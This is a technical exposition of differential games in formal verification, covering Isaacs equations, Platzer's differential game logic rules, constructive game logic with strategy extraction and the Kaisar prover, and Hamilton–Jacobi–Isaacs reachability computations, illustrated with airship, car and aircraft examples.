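A player's strategy in a differential game maps the opponent's input over time to an input for the player. For the game to be fair, the strategy must not depend on the opponent's future inputs. If two of the opponent's inputs agree up to time s, the responses to them must also agree up to time s. Such strategies are called "nonanticipative". They may depend on the opponent's past and current inputs.

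The two players cannot both react to each other's present input. If one tries to match the other's input while the other tries to avoid a match, no pair of inputs fits both strategies. The usual solution is to give one player a nonanticipative strategy and require it to win against every possible input of the other. Another is to let both players react after a short delay, as in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix, 2012).

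The right to react can decide who wins. Suppose a camera points in direction y and its target is in direction z, both between −1 and 1, and the tracking error e builds up from 0 at the rate

e′ = (y − z)²

The controller chooses the camera's position y and wins if the accumulated error e is below 1 after two seconds. If the camera can react to the target's position z, the controller sets y = z and e stays at 0. If the target can react to the camera instead, it moves to z = −1 when y ≥ 0 and to z = 1 when y < 0. The camera and target are then always at least 1 apart, so e reaches at least 2 and the controller loses.

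### Values and the Isaacs equation

To analyse such a game, we replace winning and losing with a payoff g that measures the controller's margin at a fixed final time T. For an aircraft, g might be the distance to an obstacle minus the safe distance. The controller tries to maximise g and the environment tries to minimise it. The value of a state is the payoff when both play optimally from that state.

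The game has two values, depending on which player can react to the other. The lower value applies when the environment can react and the upper value when the controller can, so the lower value never exceeds the upper. For the camera, with g = 1 − e, the lower value is −1 and the upper value is 1.

A positive value means the controller can win, and a negative value means the environment can. A value of exactly zero may mean only that the controller can get as close to zero as it likes without reaching it.

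The lower value V depends on the time t and the state x, and it satisfies the Isaacs equation:

```
V_t + max_y min_z f(x, y, z)·∇V = 0,     V(T, x) = g(x)
```

Here V_t is the rate at which V changes with time at a fixed state, and f·∇V is the rate at which V changes because the state moves. When both players play their best, these two rates cancel. The upper value satisfies the same equation with min_z max_y in place of max_y min_z.

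Value functions often have kinks, where they have no gradient, so mathematicians use viscosity solutions, which satisfy the equation where the function is smooth and satisfy certain inequalities at the kinks. Isaacs found his equations by intuition, and mathematicians proved only in the 1980s that they describe the values of these games.

If the two orders of max and min agree for every state x and every vector q,

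```
max_y min_z f(x, y, z)·q  =  min_z max_y f(x, y, z)·q
```

then both values satisfy the same equation and are therefore equal. This is the Isaacs condition, and under it the right to react makes no difference to the value. It holds whenever the two inputs make separate contributions that add up, because each player's best input then does not depend on the other's. The cart, which accelerates at a + d, is an example. A controller that commits first gets nowhere, so in continuous play a controller that reacts can guarantee no more. The camera violates the condition, because there the two orders give different rates, 0 and 1.

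When the condition fails, a game can still have a single value if the players choose at random. Buckdahn and colleagues divide time into short intervals and let each player draw inputs at random, independently of the other's draw in that interval. They prove that the lower and upper values approach the same limit as the intervals shrink. In the camera game, a target that jumps to −1 or 1 by coin toss makes the error grow at an average rate of y² + 1. The camera's best choice is y = 0, so the error grows by 1 per second on average, just as if the target could see the camera. *Zero-sum and nonzero-sum differential games without Isaacs condition* (Li and Li, 2015) extends the method to games in which each player has private information about the payoff and randomizes partly to hide it. These values are averages, but a winning strategy in dGL has to succeed every time.

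### Differential games inside dGL

Differential games have no programs, tests or sudden changes of mode. In *Differential Hybrid Games*, Platzer adds them to dGL as a new kind of basic move, which can appear anywhere in a hybrid game:

```
x′ = f(x, y, z) &ᵈ y ∈ Y & z ∈ Z
```

Demon steers with y and Angel steers with z. Angel sees Demon's current y and decides when the motion stops, but she must first commit to a finite limit on its duration. In Platzer's safety examples, the controller is Demon. To make Angel the controller, we put the dual operator around the whole game. She then steers with y, while Demon steers with z, sees her current y, and decides when the motion stops.

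The player who controls the clock doesn't have to announce the stopping time, and this can change who wins. Suppose a car starts 9 metres before the middle of a zone 2 metres long and drives at 1 to 2 metres per second. The opponent must stop the clock between 4 and 8 seconds after the start, and the car wins if it is then inside the zone. If the opponent announces 6 seconds, the car can drive at 1.5 metres per second and be in the middle of the zone when the clock stops. Without an announcement, the car can guarantee a win only by being in the zone from 4 to 8 seconds after the start, but even at its slowest it crosses the zone in 2 seconds.

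Earlier, simultaneous moves left neither player with a winning strategy in some games. Here, one player always sees the other's current input, so one of them always has a winning strategy and Platzer's determinacy theorem also applies.

### The differential game invariant rule

To prove that the controller can keep a condition F true, one could try to solve the game, but its motion depends on two inputs that each respond to the other. Platzer's rule avoids this. With Angel as the controller, it is

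```
from      ∃y ∈ Y ∀z ∈ Z F′
conclude  F → ⟨(x′ = f(x, y, z) &ᵈ y ∈ Y & z ∈ Z)ᵈ⟩ F
```

The premise must hold in every state x. F′ is the result of differentiating F and replacing x′ with f(x, y, z). If F is g > 0 or g ≥ 0, then F′ is the condition that the rate of change of g is at least zero. If F joins several conditions with "and" or "or", then F′ is the condition that this holds for all of them. The sets Y and Z must be closed and bounded, and f must be bounded.

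At each point, the controller needs a single input y that keeps the margin from shrinking for every input z of the environment, because the environment sees y before it chooses z. The camera fails this test because no single camera direction stops the error from growing for every target direction, even though each target direction has some camera direction that does.

A pursuit game from Isaacs's work passes it. A pursuer at position l moves at up to speed L, and an evader at position m moves at up to speed M, with M at least as large as L. Both can turn instantly. The evader wants to keep |l − m|² > 0, so the premise is

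```
∃y ∀z  2(l − m)·(Lz − My) ≥ 0
```

where y and z are vectors of length at most 1. If the evader heads directly away from the pursuer, its own motion contributes 2M|l − m| to this rate, and the pursuer can subtract at most 2L|l − m|. The premise is therefore true, and the evader can avoid capture for any length of time.

A companion rule, differential game refinement, transfers a proof from one game to another. It applies if the controller can reproduce in the new game every motion it relied on in the old one, and the environment can do nothing in the new game that it couldn't do in the old one.

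### Why such a short rule needed a long proof

The claim that a margin stays positive if it never has to shrink needs a proof, because the premise provides a good input at each point separately, whereas the controller needs a single input signal over time. If the controller always uses the best input, that input can jump so abruptly from one point to the next that the differential equation has no solution.

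Platzer avoids constructing that input by comparing the margin g with the lower value V. Since g doesn't depend on time, the premise means that g satisfies the Isaacs equation with "≥ 0" in place of "= 0". By a known comparison theorem, such a function never exceeds the true solution V if it doesn't exceed V at time T. Here the two are equal at T, so V is always at least g. If g is positive at the start, V is too, and the controller can win at time T. The same argument works for every T.

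The environment may also stop early, so Platzer gives it an extra input that can slow or freeze the motion. Stopping early is then the same as freezing the state until time T, and the comparison still works. When F combines several conditions, the smallest of their margins has kinks, and the proof needs viscosity solutions to handle them. Someone who uses the rule only has to check a formula of real arithmetic.

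The published theorem covers conditions with ≥ as well as >, and for ≥ it goes slightly too far. Suppose the controller must always choose either y = 1 or y = −1 in

x′ = y, w′ = xy

and has to keep w ≤ 0, starting from x = w = 0. The premise holds, because in every state one of the two choices makes xy zero or negative. (Limiting xy to the range from −1 to 1 makes the rates bounded and changes nothing near the start.) But w equals x²/2 throughout, and x cannot stay at 0, so w becomes positive at once. By switching rapidly the controller can keep w as small as it likes, but it can't keep it at zero. This is the borderline case in which the value is zero and the controller still loses.

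Any positive margin at the start removes the problem. For example, if w starts at −0.01, the controller only has to switch before x is more than about 0.14 from 0.

### Reaching a goal

For reachability goals, Platzer's differential game variants replace "does not shrink" with "grows at a minimum rate". Angel now controls the clock as well as y, and she wants to reach g ≥ 0:

```
from      ∃ε > 0 ∀x ∃y ∈ Y ∀z ∈ Z (g ≤ 0 → g′ ≥ ε)
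conclude  ⟨x′ = f(x, y, z) &ᵈ z ∈ Z & y ∈ Y⟩ g ≥ 0
```

The rate ε has to be the same everywhere, because a point that approaches 0 at a speed equal to its remaining distance always makes progress but never arrives. The rule's premise is also stricter than the game, since it requires a single y that works for every z, even though Angel may see Demon's current input. This stricter requirement made the soundness proof easier.

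In Platzer's spiral game, Angel controls how fast a point moves toward or away from the centre, and Demon controls how fast it circles. Angel wants to bring the point within distance 1 of the centre. If she steers inward as hard as she can, the squared distance s falls at the rate 2s whatever Demon does. Outside the target this rate is at least 2, so ε = 2 works as the lower bound. From a distance of 3, s has to fall from 9 to 1, which takes at most 4 seconds by this bound. It takes about 1.1 seconds in practice because s falls faster farther out.

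### An airship in turbulent wind

Platzer's main example combines both kinds of game. An airship at position x flies at a fixed height. The wind carries it at velocity v, its propeller adds a velocity of up to p in any direction, and local turbulence adds up to r in any direction. It must stay out of a circle of radius c around an obstacle at o. Turbulence changes all the time, but a new wind or a new obstacle appears only now and then. With Angel as the airship, the formula is

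```
c > 0 ∧ |x − o|² ≥ c² →
  ⟨( v := ⊗; o := ⊗; c := ⊗; !C;
     (x′ = v + py + rz &ᵈ y ∈ B & z ∈ B)ᵈ )×⟩ |x − o|² ≥ c²
```

where B contains the vectors of length at most 1. In each round Demon picks a wind and an obstacle that satisfy a condition C, and then the propeller and the turbulence play a differential game for as long as he likes.

If the turbulence is stronger than the propeller, the airship cannot be steered reliably. If p is at least |v| + r, the propeller can overpower everything, and the airship is safe from any position outside the obstacle. The interesting case is

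0 ≤ r < p ≤ |v| + r

where the airship can outdo the turbulence but may be unable to hold its position against the wind as well. It then has to move sideways early enough. Against the worst turbulence, it gains on the obstacle's edge at only p − r, so moving sideways by c can take c/(p − r) seconds, during which the wind carries it a distance of c|v|/(p − r). Platzer marks the point q that far upwind of the obstacle's centre and draws the two tangents from q to the circle. Condition C is that the airship is on or beyond at least one of these lines, on the side away from the obstacle.

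Platzer's illustration uses p = 3/4 and r = 1/2. If one unit is 20 metres per second, the propeller provides 15 metres per second and the turbulence 10. Suppose the wind also blows at 20 metres per second and the obstacle has a radius of 100 metres. Against the worst turbulence, the airship can take 20 seconds to move 100 metres sideways. The wind carries it 400 metres in that time, so q is 400 metres upwind of the centre. To be sure of missing the obstacle, an airship 200 metres upwind of the centre must be at least about 52 metres to one side of the line through q and the centre. From 40 metres to the side, its best course against the worst turbulence would bring it within 89 metres of the centre, so it would hit the obstacle.

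Once C holds, the airship can keep one heading, at right angles to the tangent and away from the obstacle. The wind carries it back toward the tangent at 5 metres per second, and turbulence can add at most 10. The propeller provides 15, so the airship never crosses the tangent. Every point on or beyond a tangent is outside the circle, which proves the result for one round. The loop rule extends the proof to any number of rounds, because each round begins with a test that C is true. The borderline problem with ≥ doesn't arise, since a constant heading is enough.

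The safety guarantee depends heavily on the test `!C`. If the airship is 150 metres from the obstacle's centre when the wind turns and blows it straight toward the obstacle, turbulence can force a collision. The model rules out this wind change because Demon would fail his test and lose, but nothing prevents it in real weather. C is also stricter than necessary, because it excludes positions directly downwind of the obstacle, where the wind carries the airship to safety.

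### What hybrid games can already express

Differential games are convenient but add no expressive power to dGL, at least for the goals Platzer considers, which are built entirely from > conditions or entirely from ≥ conditions. *Differential Hybrid Games* shows how to translate them into formulas without continuous inputs. The translation uses the value function because nonanticipative strategies are too complicated to refer to in formulas about real numbers. A continuous function is determined by its values at rational points, and a single real number can encode the infinite list of these values. A formula can therefore express that some number encodes a solution of the Isaacs equation that is positive in the current state. The version for ≥ must also handle values of zero, so the result for > is more certain.

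This translation needs only dL. Hybrid games can express more than dL, so Platzer concludes that differential games alone are strictly less expressive than hybrid games. Without an opponent, by contrast, hybrid systems can be reduced to differential equations alone.

The translation helps little in proving that a particular controller wins. It would replace the airship's short calculation with a statement about a number that encodes an entire value function, and whoever writes the proof would still have to find that function or a bound on it.

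## Proofs that contain the strategy: constructive differential game logic

A dGL proof may omit the controller's moves, for example by showing only that Demon cannot win, or it may rely on decisions that no computer can make. Constructive differential game logic (CdGL) is a version of dGL that excludes both kinds of proof, so every CdGL proof contains a program that plays the winning strategy.

### A choice that no program can make

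Suppose Demon cuts a cake of size 1 into pieces of size x and 1 − x. Angel then takes one piece and wants at least half of the cake:

```
⟨x := ⊗; !(0 ≤ x ≤ 1); (a := x ∪ a := 1 − x)⟩ a ≥ 0.5
```

The classical proof is short. Either x ≥ 0.5, and Angel takes the first piece, or x < 0.5, and she takes the second.

A program cannot follow this proof if x may be any real number, because it can only work with approximations of x, even though these can be arbitrarily precise. Suppose every measurement returns 0.5. The program has to choose eventually, and suppose it takes the first piece after a measurement with an error of up to a billionth. The measurements could have been the same if that piece were half a billionth too small, and Angel would then have lost. Taking the second piece fails in the same way when the first is slightly too large.

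The problem disappears if Angel accepts any piece larger than 0.499. She measures x with an error below 0.001, takes the first piece if the result is at least 0.5, and otherwise takes the second. The problem also disappears if x is always a fraction, because a program can compare fractions exactly. *Constructive Game Logic* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2020) can use cake-cutting as an example because all variables in its logic, a constructive version of Parikh's game logic, hold fractions. CdGL, which Bohrer and Platzer introduced in *Constructive Hybrid Games*, adds real numbers and differential equations.

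### Proofs as programs

In constructive logic, a proof of "A or B" must show which of the two is true, and a proof that some number has a property must include a way to compute that number. The principle that every statement is either true or false is not an axiom, because it would give "A or not A" without showing which. Under these rules a proof works like a program, a connection known as the Curry–Howard correspondence. In CdGL the program is a strategy:

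| Game | A proof of ⟨game⟩φ contains | A proof of [game]φ contains |
|---|---|---|
| `?Q` | Evidence for Q and for φ | A way to turn Angel's evidence for Q into evidence for φ |
| `x := *` | A program that computes x | A reply to every real number Angel might pick |
| `α ∪ β` | The choice of one game and a strategy for it | A strategy for each game |
| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | A duration, the resulting motion, and evidence that Q holds throughout | A reply to every duration for which Q holds throughout |
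| `α*` | A rule for when to stop, which must end the game after finitely many rounds | An invariant and a way to restore it in every round |
| `αᵈ` | A proof of [α]φ | A proof of ⟨α⟩φ |

In these games, as before, Angel makes the choices outside the dual operator. *Constructive Game Logic* instead calls the player with the program Angel in both columns. Only the winner's strategy has to be a program. It must work against every move the opponent could make, including choosing numbers that no program can compute, since the environment is rarely a computer.

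Nim shows how a proof turns into code. Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 counters from a pile, and the player who empties it loses. Angel can win if the pile size on her turn does not leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. She removes 3 counters if the remainder is 0, 1 if it is 2, and 2 if it is 3. Demon then always faces a remainder of 1 and eventually has to take the last counter. The three cases of the proof become three branches of a program.

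*Constructive Hybrid Games* also defines a function, `play`, that runs two strategies against each other. It takes a starting state, a strategy for Angel with goal φ and a strategy for Demon with goal ψ. At `α ∪ β`, Angel's strategy picks a game and `play` looks up Demon's strategy for it. At a differential equation, Angel's strategy supplies a duration and Demon's strategy responds to it. At a dual operator, the two strategies swap places. `play` returns a final state and evidence that both φ and ψ are true there.

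### What replaces determinacy

If ψ is the opposite of φ, no final state can satisfy both, so the two players still cannot both have winning strategies in CdGL. But the other half of determinacy, that at least one player has a winning strategy, no longer holds. In the cake game, no program wins for Angel, and Demon cannot win either because every cut leaves a piece of at least half.

Adding determinacy as an axiom would also bring back double-negation elimination, which constructive logic excludes. For the game `?true`, which does nothing, the classical axiom ¬⟨α⟩¬φ → [α]φ becomes ¬¬φ → φ. A proof that φ cannot be false would then be enough to prove φ, even though it may contain no strategy.

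dGL uses determinacy to define the dual operator: Angel wins αᵈ exactly when she could not have forced the opposite goal in α. CdGL instead uses the axiom

```
⟨αᵈ⟩φ ↔ [α]φ
```

Angel wins after the roles swap if she has a strategy for the role Demon played before. Neither kind of formula is now the negation of the other, so each needs its own proof rules.

### Motion and loops

Most of dGL's methods for continuous motion also work in the constructive logic. If a formula for the solution is known, a proof can use it directly. Otherwise, a constructive version of the Picard–Lindelöf theorem provides an algorithm that approximates the motion to any precision, as long as the rates of change do not vary too abruptly from one state to the next.

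Invariants also work as before. Their usual justification is the mean value theorem, which has a constructive version too.

Angel has to supply a duration to prove that a motion reaches a target. Suppose a vehicle is 30 metres from its target and always approaches it at 2 metres per second or more. The proof then contains a duration of 15 seconds and evidence that the motion can continue that long.

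In a loop, Angel needs a measure of the remaining work that falls by at least some minimum amount each round. A program may be unable to distinguish a measure of exactly zero from a very small one, so it may play one unnecessary round before stopping.

### From a proof to a driving controller

The main example in *Constructive Hybrid Games* is a car that starts from rest at position 0 and has to stop exactly at position g without ever passing it. In each control cycle Angel picks an acceleration between −B and A, and Demon decides how long the cycle lasts, from T/2 to T:

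```
⟨( a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A); t := 0;
   {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}ᵈ;
   ?(x ≤ g); !(t ≥ T/2) )*⟩ (x = g ∧ v = 0)
```

Angel has to pass her test x ≤ g before Demon has to show that enough time has passed, so she must be safe at every moment of the cycle, including the first half.

The proof uses g − x as the measure of remaining work, which gives the program its loop. To pick a, the proof first sets C to the smaller of A and B. It then looks for the acceleration that leaves the car just enough room to brake at rate C after a full cycle:

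```
(v + aT)² / 2C  =  g − (x + vT + aT²/2)
```

The left side is the distance the car will need to stop, and the right side is the distance it will have left. Solving for a and limiting the result to C gives the controller:

```
repeat until g − x is 0:
    r := √(C²T² − 4CTv + 8C(g − x))
    a := min(C, (r − CT − 2v) / 2T)
    hold a until the next cycle
```

Angel's test on a adds no code because the proof shows that she always passes it. Demon's motion adds only the code that reads the new x and v.

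Suppose C is 2 metres per second squared, T is 1 second and the goal is 100 metres away. At 36 metres and 12 metres per second, the equation gives about 2.3, so the car accelerates at its limit of 2. A second later it is at 49 metres, travelling at 14 metres per second, and it brakes at about 1.7.

The program never has to determine whether it is in the accelerating or braking phase, because it can compute the minimum of two numbers to any precision without determining which is smaller. Similarly, Angel could compute the size of the larger piece of cake without knowing which piece it was.

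This proof was done on paper, and the controller can overshoot when the car is near the goal. If the car is 6.25 centimetres away and moving at 0.5 metres per second, braking at 2 metres per second squared would stop it exactly at the goal. The formula gives only 1, so the car stops 6.25 centimetres past the goal. The equation applies only to the end of a full cycle, by which time a car that kept the same acceleration would have reversed back past the goal. But the model does not let the car reverse, and Demon can end the cycle as soon as the car stops. Once the goal is less than vT/2 away, the controller should brake at v²/(2(g − x)), which stops the car exactly at the goal.

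The formula is true, but for an unintended reason. In the first round, Angel can order the stationary car to brake. Any motion would make v negative, so Demon cannot let time pass. He then fails his test t ≥ T/2, and Angel wins without the car moving. This is one of the modelling errors described earlier. A constructive proof could contain this useless strategy, since a strategy only has to win the game as written.

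### Turning a game into a hybrid system

Once Angel's strategy is fixed, only Demon has choices left, and the game becomes a hybrid system without an opponent. Bohrer and Platzer (2020), in *Refining Constructive Hybrid Games*, turn this piece of folklore into a theorem. One of their examples is a cart that two players push from opposite sides. Demon picks his push L, Angel sees it and picks R, and the cart moves at speed L + R. Angel wants the cart to stay at its starting point x₀:

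```
⟨( (L := −1 ∩ L := 1); (R := −1 ∪ R := 1);
   {x′ = L + R & x_l ≤ x ≤ x_r}ᵈ )×⟩ x = x₀
```

(In the paper, Angel is also the player with the strategy, but the formula has square brackets because Demon makes the outer choices.) Angel wins by pushing against Demon. Writing this strategy into the game gives a dL formula:

```
[( (L := −1; R := 1;  {x′ = L + R & x_l ≤ x ≤ x_r})
 ∪ (L := 1;  R := −1; {x′ = L + R & x_l ≤ x ≤ x_r}) )*] x = x₀
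```

Bohrer and Platzer call this operation "inlining" and prove that its result contains no dual operators, satisfies the same goal as the game, and refines the game. One game refines another if, for every goal, any winning strategy for the first can be converted into a winning strategy for the second. All three properties are necessary. Without refinement, inlining could replace every game with the test `?false`, which satisfies any goal in dL because it has no successful runs. If the result could contain dual operators, inlining could return the original game.

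Inlining also lets a designer combine goals, which separate game proofs do not allow in general. If a strategy achieves φ and the inlined system also satisfies ψ, then Angel can achieve both in the original game. For example, after proving that the strategy u = 2.5g keeps the convoy from colliding when T = 0.4 seconds, the designer can check the upper limit on the gap separately in dL.

The theorem lets designers use existing dL tools on games, even though games can express more than dL. But someone first has to find the strategy and prove that it wins. The theorem also requires the proof to be in a standard form and excludes tests that contain games. Bohrer and Platzer know of no practical use for such tests.

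For reachability goals, the dL formula guarantees only that every completed run ends at the goal, not that the controller will complete one. The original proof establishes completion through a measure that decreases each round.

If the proof uses invariants for the motion, inlining can replace the differential equation with the looser condition that the invariants hold. This is useful because a real car never follows an equation exactly but may stay within the bounds the proof requires.

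### Kaisar, a proof checker for CdGL

*Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bohrer and Platzer, 2021) presents Kaisar, the first software for writing and checking CdGL proofs. The user writes the controller's strategy as a program and adds statements that should be true at particular points. Kaisar tries to prove these statements, prompts the user for help where it fails, and works out which game the strategy wins. It can also check whether the strategy wins a game that the user wrote separately.

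One of its standard patterns is a controller that checks proposals from unverified software. For the follower car, such a controller would accept a proposed speed u if uT ≤ g and otherwise stop. Kaisar compares the real numbers uT and g up to a small margin δ. The controller always accepts a proposal that satisfies the condition by at least δ. If the proposal satisfies it by less, the controller may either accept it or stop, and both are safe. The cake game has no such overlap between its two choices.

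Kaisar's version of driving to a goal also allows for a margin. In each cycle, the car sets its speed to arrive after exactly T seconds. Demon may end the cycle as early as T/2 seconds, so the car is guaranteed to cover only half of the remaining distance. It might never reach the goal exactly, but it can get as close as the designer likes. With a goal 100 metres away and a tolerance parameter of 0.5 metres, the car needs at most eight cycles, and the proof guarantees that it stops within 1 metre of the goal without passing it. The motion in this model has no condition on the velocity, so Demon can always let enough time pass, and Angel cannot win by trapping him.

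Bohrer and Platzer compared Kaisar with Bellerophon, the proof language of KeYmaera X, on seven driving models. The table gives the total lines for each model and its proof:

| Driving model | Bellerophon | Kaisar |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road, controlled speed | 15 | 7 |
| The same, with checks on an unverified controller | 42 | 10 |
| The same, with a loop that Angel times | 39 | 9 |
| The same, reaching a goal without passing it | 28 | 15 |
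| Reaching the goal with an inexact actuator | 29 | 16 |
| Curved motion with inexact sensors and actuators | 88 | 62 |
| Curved motion along waypoints with speed limits | 294 | 491 |

The Kaisar proofs had fewer lines for every model except the last, where Kaisar had to repeat parts of a proof that Bellerophon could share between cases. The comparison is weak evidence of how much work Kaisar would save other people, because Kaisar's designers wrote the Kaisar proofs and four of the Bellerophon proofs. They also caution that shorter proofs do not necessarily take less effort.

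These results cover writing and checking proofs, but not the code generated from them. For hybrid systems, the earlier tool VeriPhy generates a controller that replaces potentially unsafe commands with safe ones, along with a machine-checked proof that the code is correct. Bohrer's 2021 thesis describes a tool that applies a similar approach to Kaisar strategies. Bohrer's project page, *Constructive Hybrid Games in Game Logic*, describes follow-up work that brought constructive games into tools covering the whole path from model to code.

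### From extracted strategy to deployed code

A CdGL strategy computes with real numbers to any precision that the next step requires. But a car's computer has a deadline, and its brakes accept only commands of limited precision, so the program must eventually stop calculating and round the result. The designer can model this rounding as a disturbance that Demon controls. In Kaisar, adding an inexact actuator to the model of driving to a goal required changing two lines of the model and three lines of the proof.

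Sensor errors need similar treatment. The driving controller above uses the exact position and speed, and an error of a few centimetres could take it past the goal. One of the curved-motion models already allows for such errors, but the designer still has to know how large they can be.

The model also assumes that the controller reads its sensors, calculates and sets the acceleration instantly. In a real car, these steps take time, and the car keeps moving under the old command until they finish. A designer can model the delay by letting the old acceleration continue for a short time after each reading, but this changes the game, so the strategy needs a new proof.

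## Computing winning regions numerically: Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability

The airship proof depended on someone noticing that two tangent lines can mark off a set of safe positions. Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs (HJI) reachability needs no such insight. It is a numerical method that approximates the whole winning region from the equations of motion, the limits on each player's inputs and the unsafe set.

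### Working backward on a grid

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and drives toward it at v metres per second. Angel controls the brakes, which can decelerate the car by up to 5 metres per second squared. Demon controls a gusty tailwind, which can accelerate it by up to 1 metre per second squared.

We first describe the unsafe set by a function l that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the car, l is simply d. Now let V(x, τ) be the smallest value that l takes during the next τ seconds if the car starts in state x and both players play their best. Angel tries to keep this minimum high, and Demon tries to push it down. At τ = 0, V equals l. For longer times it satisfies

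```
V_τ = min(0, max_y min_z f(x, y, z)·∇V)
```

where V_τ is the rate at which V changes as τ grows, y is Angel's input and z is Demon's. This is the Isaacs equation with time running backward and an upper limit of zero added, so that V can only fall as the horizon gets longer. Without that limit, a drone that flew through an obstacle would count as safe if it had come out on the other side by the end.

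To solve the equation, the computer stores V on a grid covering the state space. At each grid point it estimates the slope ∇V from the neighbouring points, finds the best y and the worst z, and updates V for a slightly longer τ. It repeats this until τ reaches a chosen horizon or V stops changing. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proved that Demon can force a collision within τ seconds from exactly those states where the true solution V is zero or negative.

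For the car, V converges to d − v²/8, because the brakes can slow the car by 4 metres per second squared even against the strongest wind. At 20 metres per second, Angel therefore needs more than 50 metres. Without wind, the boundary would be v² = 10d, the invariant that a person had to find in the earlier example of a car and a wall. Here the computer finds the boundary, but only as a curve through a table of numbers.

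The same table provides a control law. While V is positive, Angel can choose any y. When V reaches zero, she must choose the y that maximizes f·∇V against the worst-case z, which for the car means full braking.

A short horizon can make unsafe states look safe. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 18 metres in the next second even if it brakes fully against the wind, so V(x, 1) is d − 18. A one-second computation would count a car 19 metres from the wall as safe, although it is certain to crash if the wind keeps blowing. At this speed V settles only when τ reaches 5 seconds. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), V settles for many systems of interest, and the resulting region is then safe for unlimited time.

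Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, showed that the 2005 theorem can fail where V is exactly zero. In their counterexample, Demon must push with a force of exactly −1 or 1, Angel may push with anything in between, and the unsafe set is a single point. The equation implies that Demon can steer the state into that point, but Angel can prevent this by pushing with zero force until Demon has moved the state slightly off course, and then holding it there. The theorem holds if Demon's possible effects on the motion form a convex set, one that contains everything between any two of its members. A wind that can take any speed in a range satisfies this condition. Hirsch and colleagues do not consider the problem an immediate concern for practitioners.

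### Adding mode switches

So far there has been only one differential equation. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, extended the method to systems with several modes, each with its own equation, in which either player may be able to trigger a switch. Their algorithm starts with the set W of all states that are not yet unsafe and repeats three steps:

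1. Find the "escapes", the states from which Angel can force a switch that keeps the system in W.
2. Find the "traps", which are the states outside W and those from which Demon may cause a switch out of it.
3. In each mode, solve the HJI problem to find the states from which Demon can steer into a trap before Angel reaches an escape, and remove them from W.

If W stops shrinking, it is Angel's winning region. This region is the greatest fixpoint from the section on determinacy, and a numerical solver computes the part that involves motion.

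The third step uses two linked equations to extend the traps and the escapes backward at the same time. The solution of each equation stops changing wherever the other set has already reached. These sudden changes are hard to handle on a grid. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) develops a numerically better-behaved formulation for reaching one set while avoiding another.

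In one of Tomlin and colleagues' examples, two aircraft on conflicting paths must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. Both turn right by 90 degrees, fly a half circle, and return to their original headings. The algorithm finished after three rounds and produced a zone in which the aircraft may begin the manoeuvre, with an inner edge at which they must begin it. If they turn before reaching the zone, they come too close during or after the manoeuvre. The calculation also gave the smallest turning radius that works. However, the example fixes both aircraft's speeds, so Demon has no choices to make.

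The algorithm may never finish, for the same reasons that some dGL winning regions take infinitely many stages. It can also produce a Zeno strategy, which the rules of dGL exclude. To prevent this, Tomlin and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum time in each mode.

### Two aircraft, one chasing the other

The standard test of HJI solvers is a game between two aircraft at the same height. Angel steers the evader and Demon the pursuer. Each aircraft has a position and a heading, which makes six numbers, but a collision depends only on where the pursuer is relative to the evader. Three numbers are therefore enough: the pursuer's distance p ahead of the evader, its distance q to the left, and the difference ψ between their headings. In the usual version, both aircraft fly at 5 metres per second and turn at up to 1 radian per second, and they collide if they come within 5 metres of each other.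 The equations are

```
p′ = −5 + 5 cos ψ + aq
q′ = 5 sin ψ − ap
ψ′ = b − a
```

where a and b are the turn rates of the evader and the pursuer. Since both rates enter linearly, a full turn to the left or the right is always among the best choices for each player.

Mathematicians had already solved this game by hand for identical aircraft, so Mitchell and colleagues could compare their result with about 240,000 points on the exact boundary. The average error was less than 3 per cent of a grid cell's width, and the largest was about one cell. The error can go in either direction, so the solver may label a few losing states as safe. Other numerical methods, based on viability theory, can guarantee the direction of the error, but in 2005 they located the boundary only to within a cell.

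Mitchell and colleagues also tried the method on about 1,600 cases from the Oakland air traffic control centre. They computed unsafe regions in advance for various speeds and turn rates, then flagged a conflict whenever one aircraft was inside another's region. This caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. The results are good evidence that the method works as a warning system, but they don't test the evader's strategy, because none of these pilots was chasing another.

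In 2005, three-dimensional games could be solved quickly enough to explore interactively, and games with four or five dimensions were slow but feasible. Solvers are now far faster. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solved the two-aircraft game over a 2-second horizon on one workstation graphics card. This took 8.9 milliseconds with 51 points per axis and 102 milliseconds with 101 points. A robot can therefore recompute its winning region many times a second as the wind or obstacles change, instead of relying on a table computed before the mission.

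### The cost of each extra dimension

A grid with N points on each of n axes has Nⁿ points. With 100 points per axis, a three-dimensional grid has a million points and takes up 4 megabytes at 4 bytes per point. A six-dimensional grid has a trillion points and takes up 4 terabytes. If the graphics card in Weekly and Bayen's test could hold that much and worked at the same speed per point, it would need more than a day instead of a tenth of a second. A thirteen-dimensional grid has 10²⁶ points.

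Faster hardware therefore makes only about one more dimension feasible. Weekly and Bayen solved a four-dimensional game with 51 points per axis in 0.22 seconds, but they recommend other methods for games with more than four dimensions if a robot has to repeat the computation while it moves.

One such method is to split the system into parts. Suppose a drone must stay inside a box and has separate thrusters, with separate limits, for the three directions. Its state has six dimensions, a position and a velocity in each direction. If gusts in the three directions are also independent, each direction is a separate game. Three grids of 10,000 points then replace one grid of a trillion, with no loss of accuracy, because Angel wins the full game exactly when she wins all three small ones. Separate guarantees did not combine in the convoy game because both concerned the same speed, but here they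 depend on different thrusters.

Few systems split into fully independent games. If the drone has to tilt to move sideways, for example, it loses some lift, so the three games affect each other. For such systems, Mitchell and colleagues suggest storing only lower-dimensional projections of the unsafe region. These projections overestimate the unsafe region, which preserves safety but may leave the controller little room to operate. Wang and colleagues recommend grids for small systems with known equations, decomposition for larger ones where the extra design work is worthwhile, and machine learning for systems with many dimensions.

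### Neural networks in place of grids

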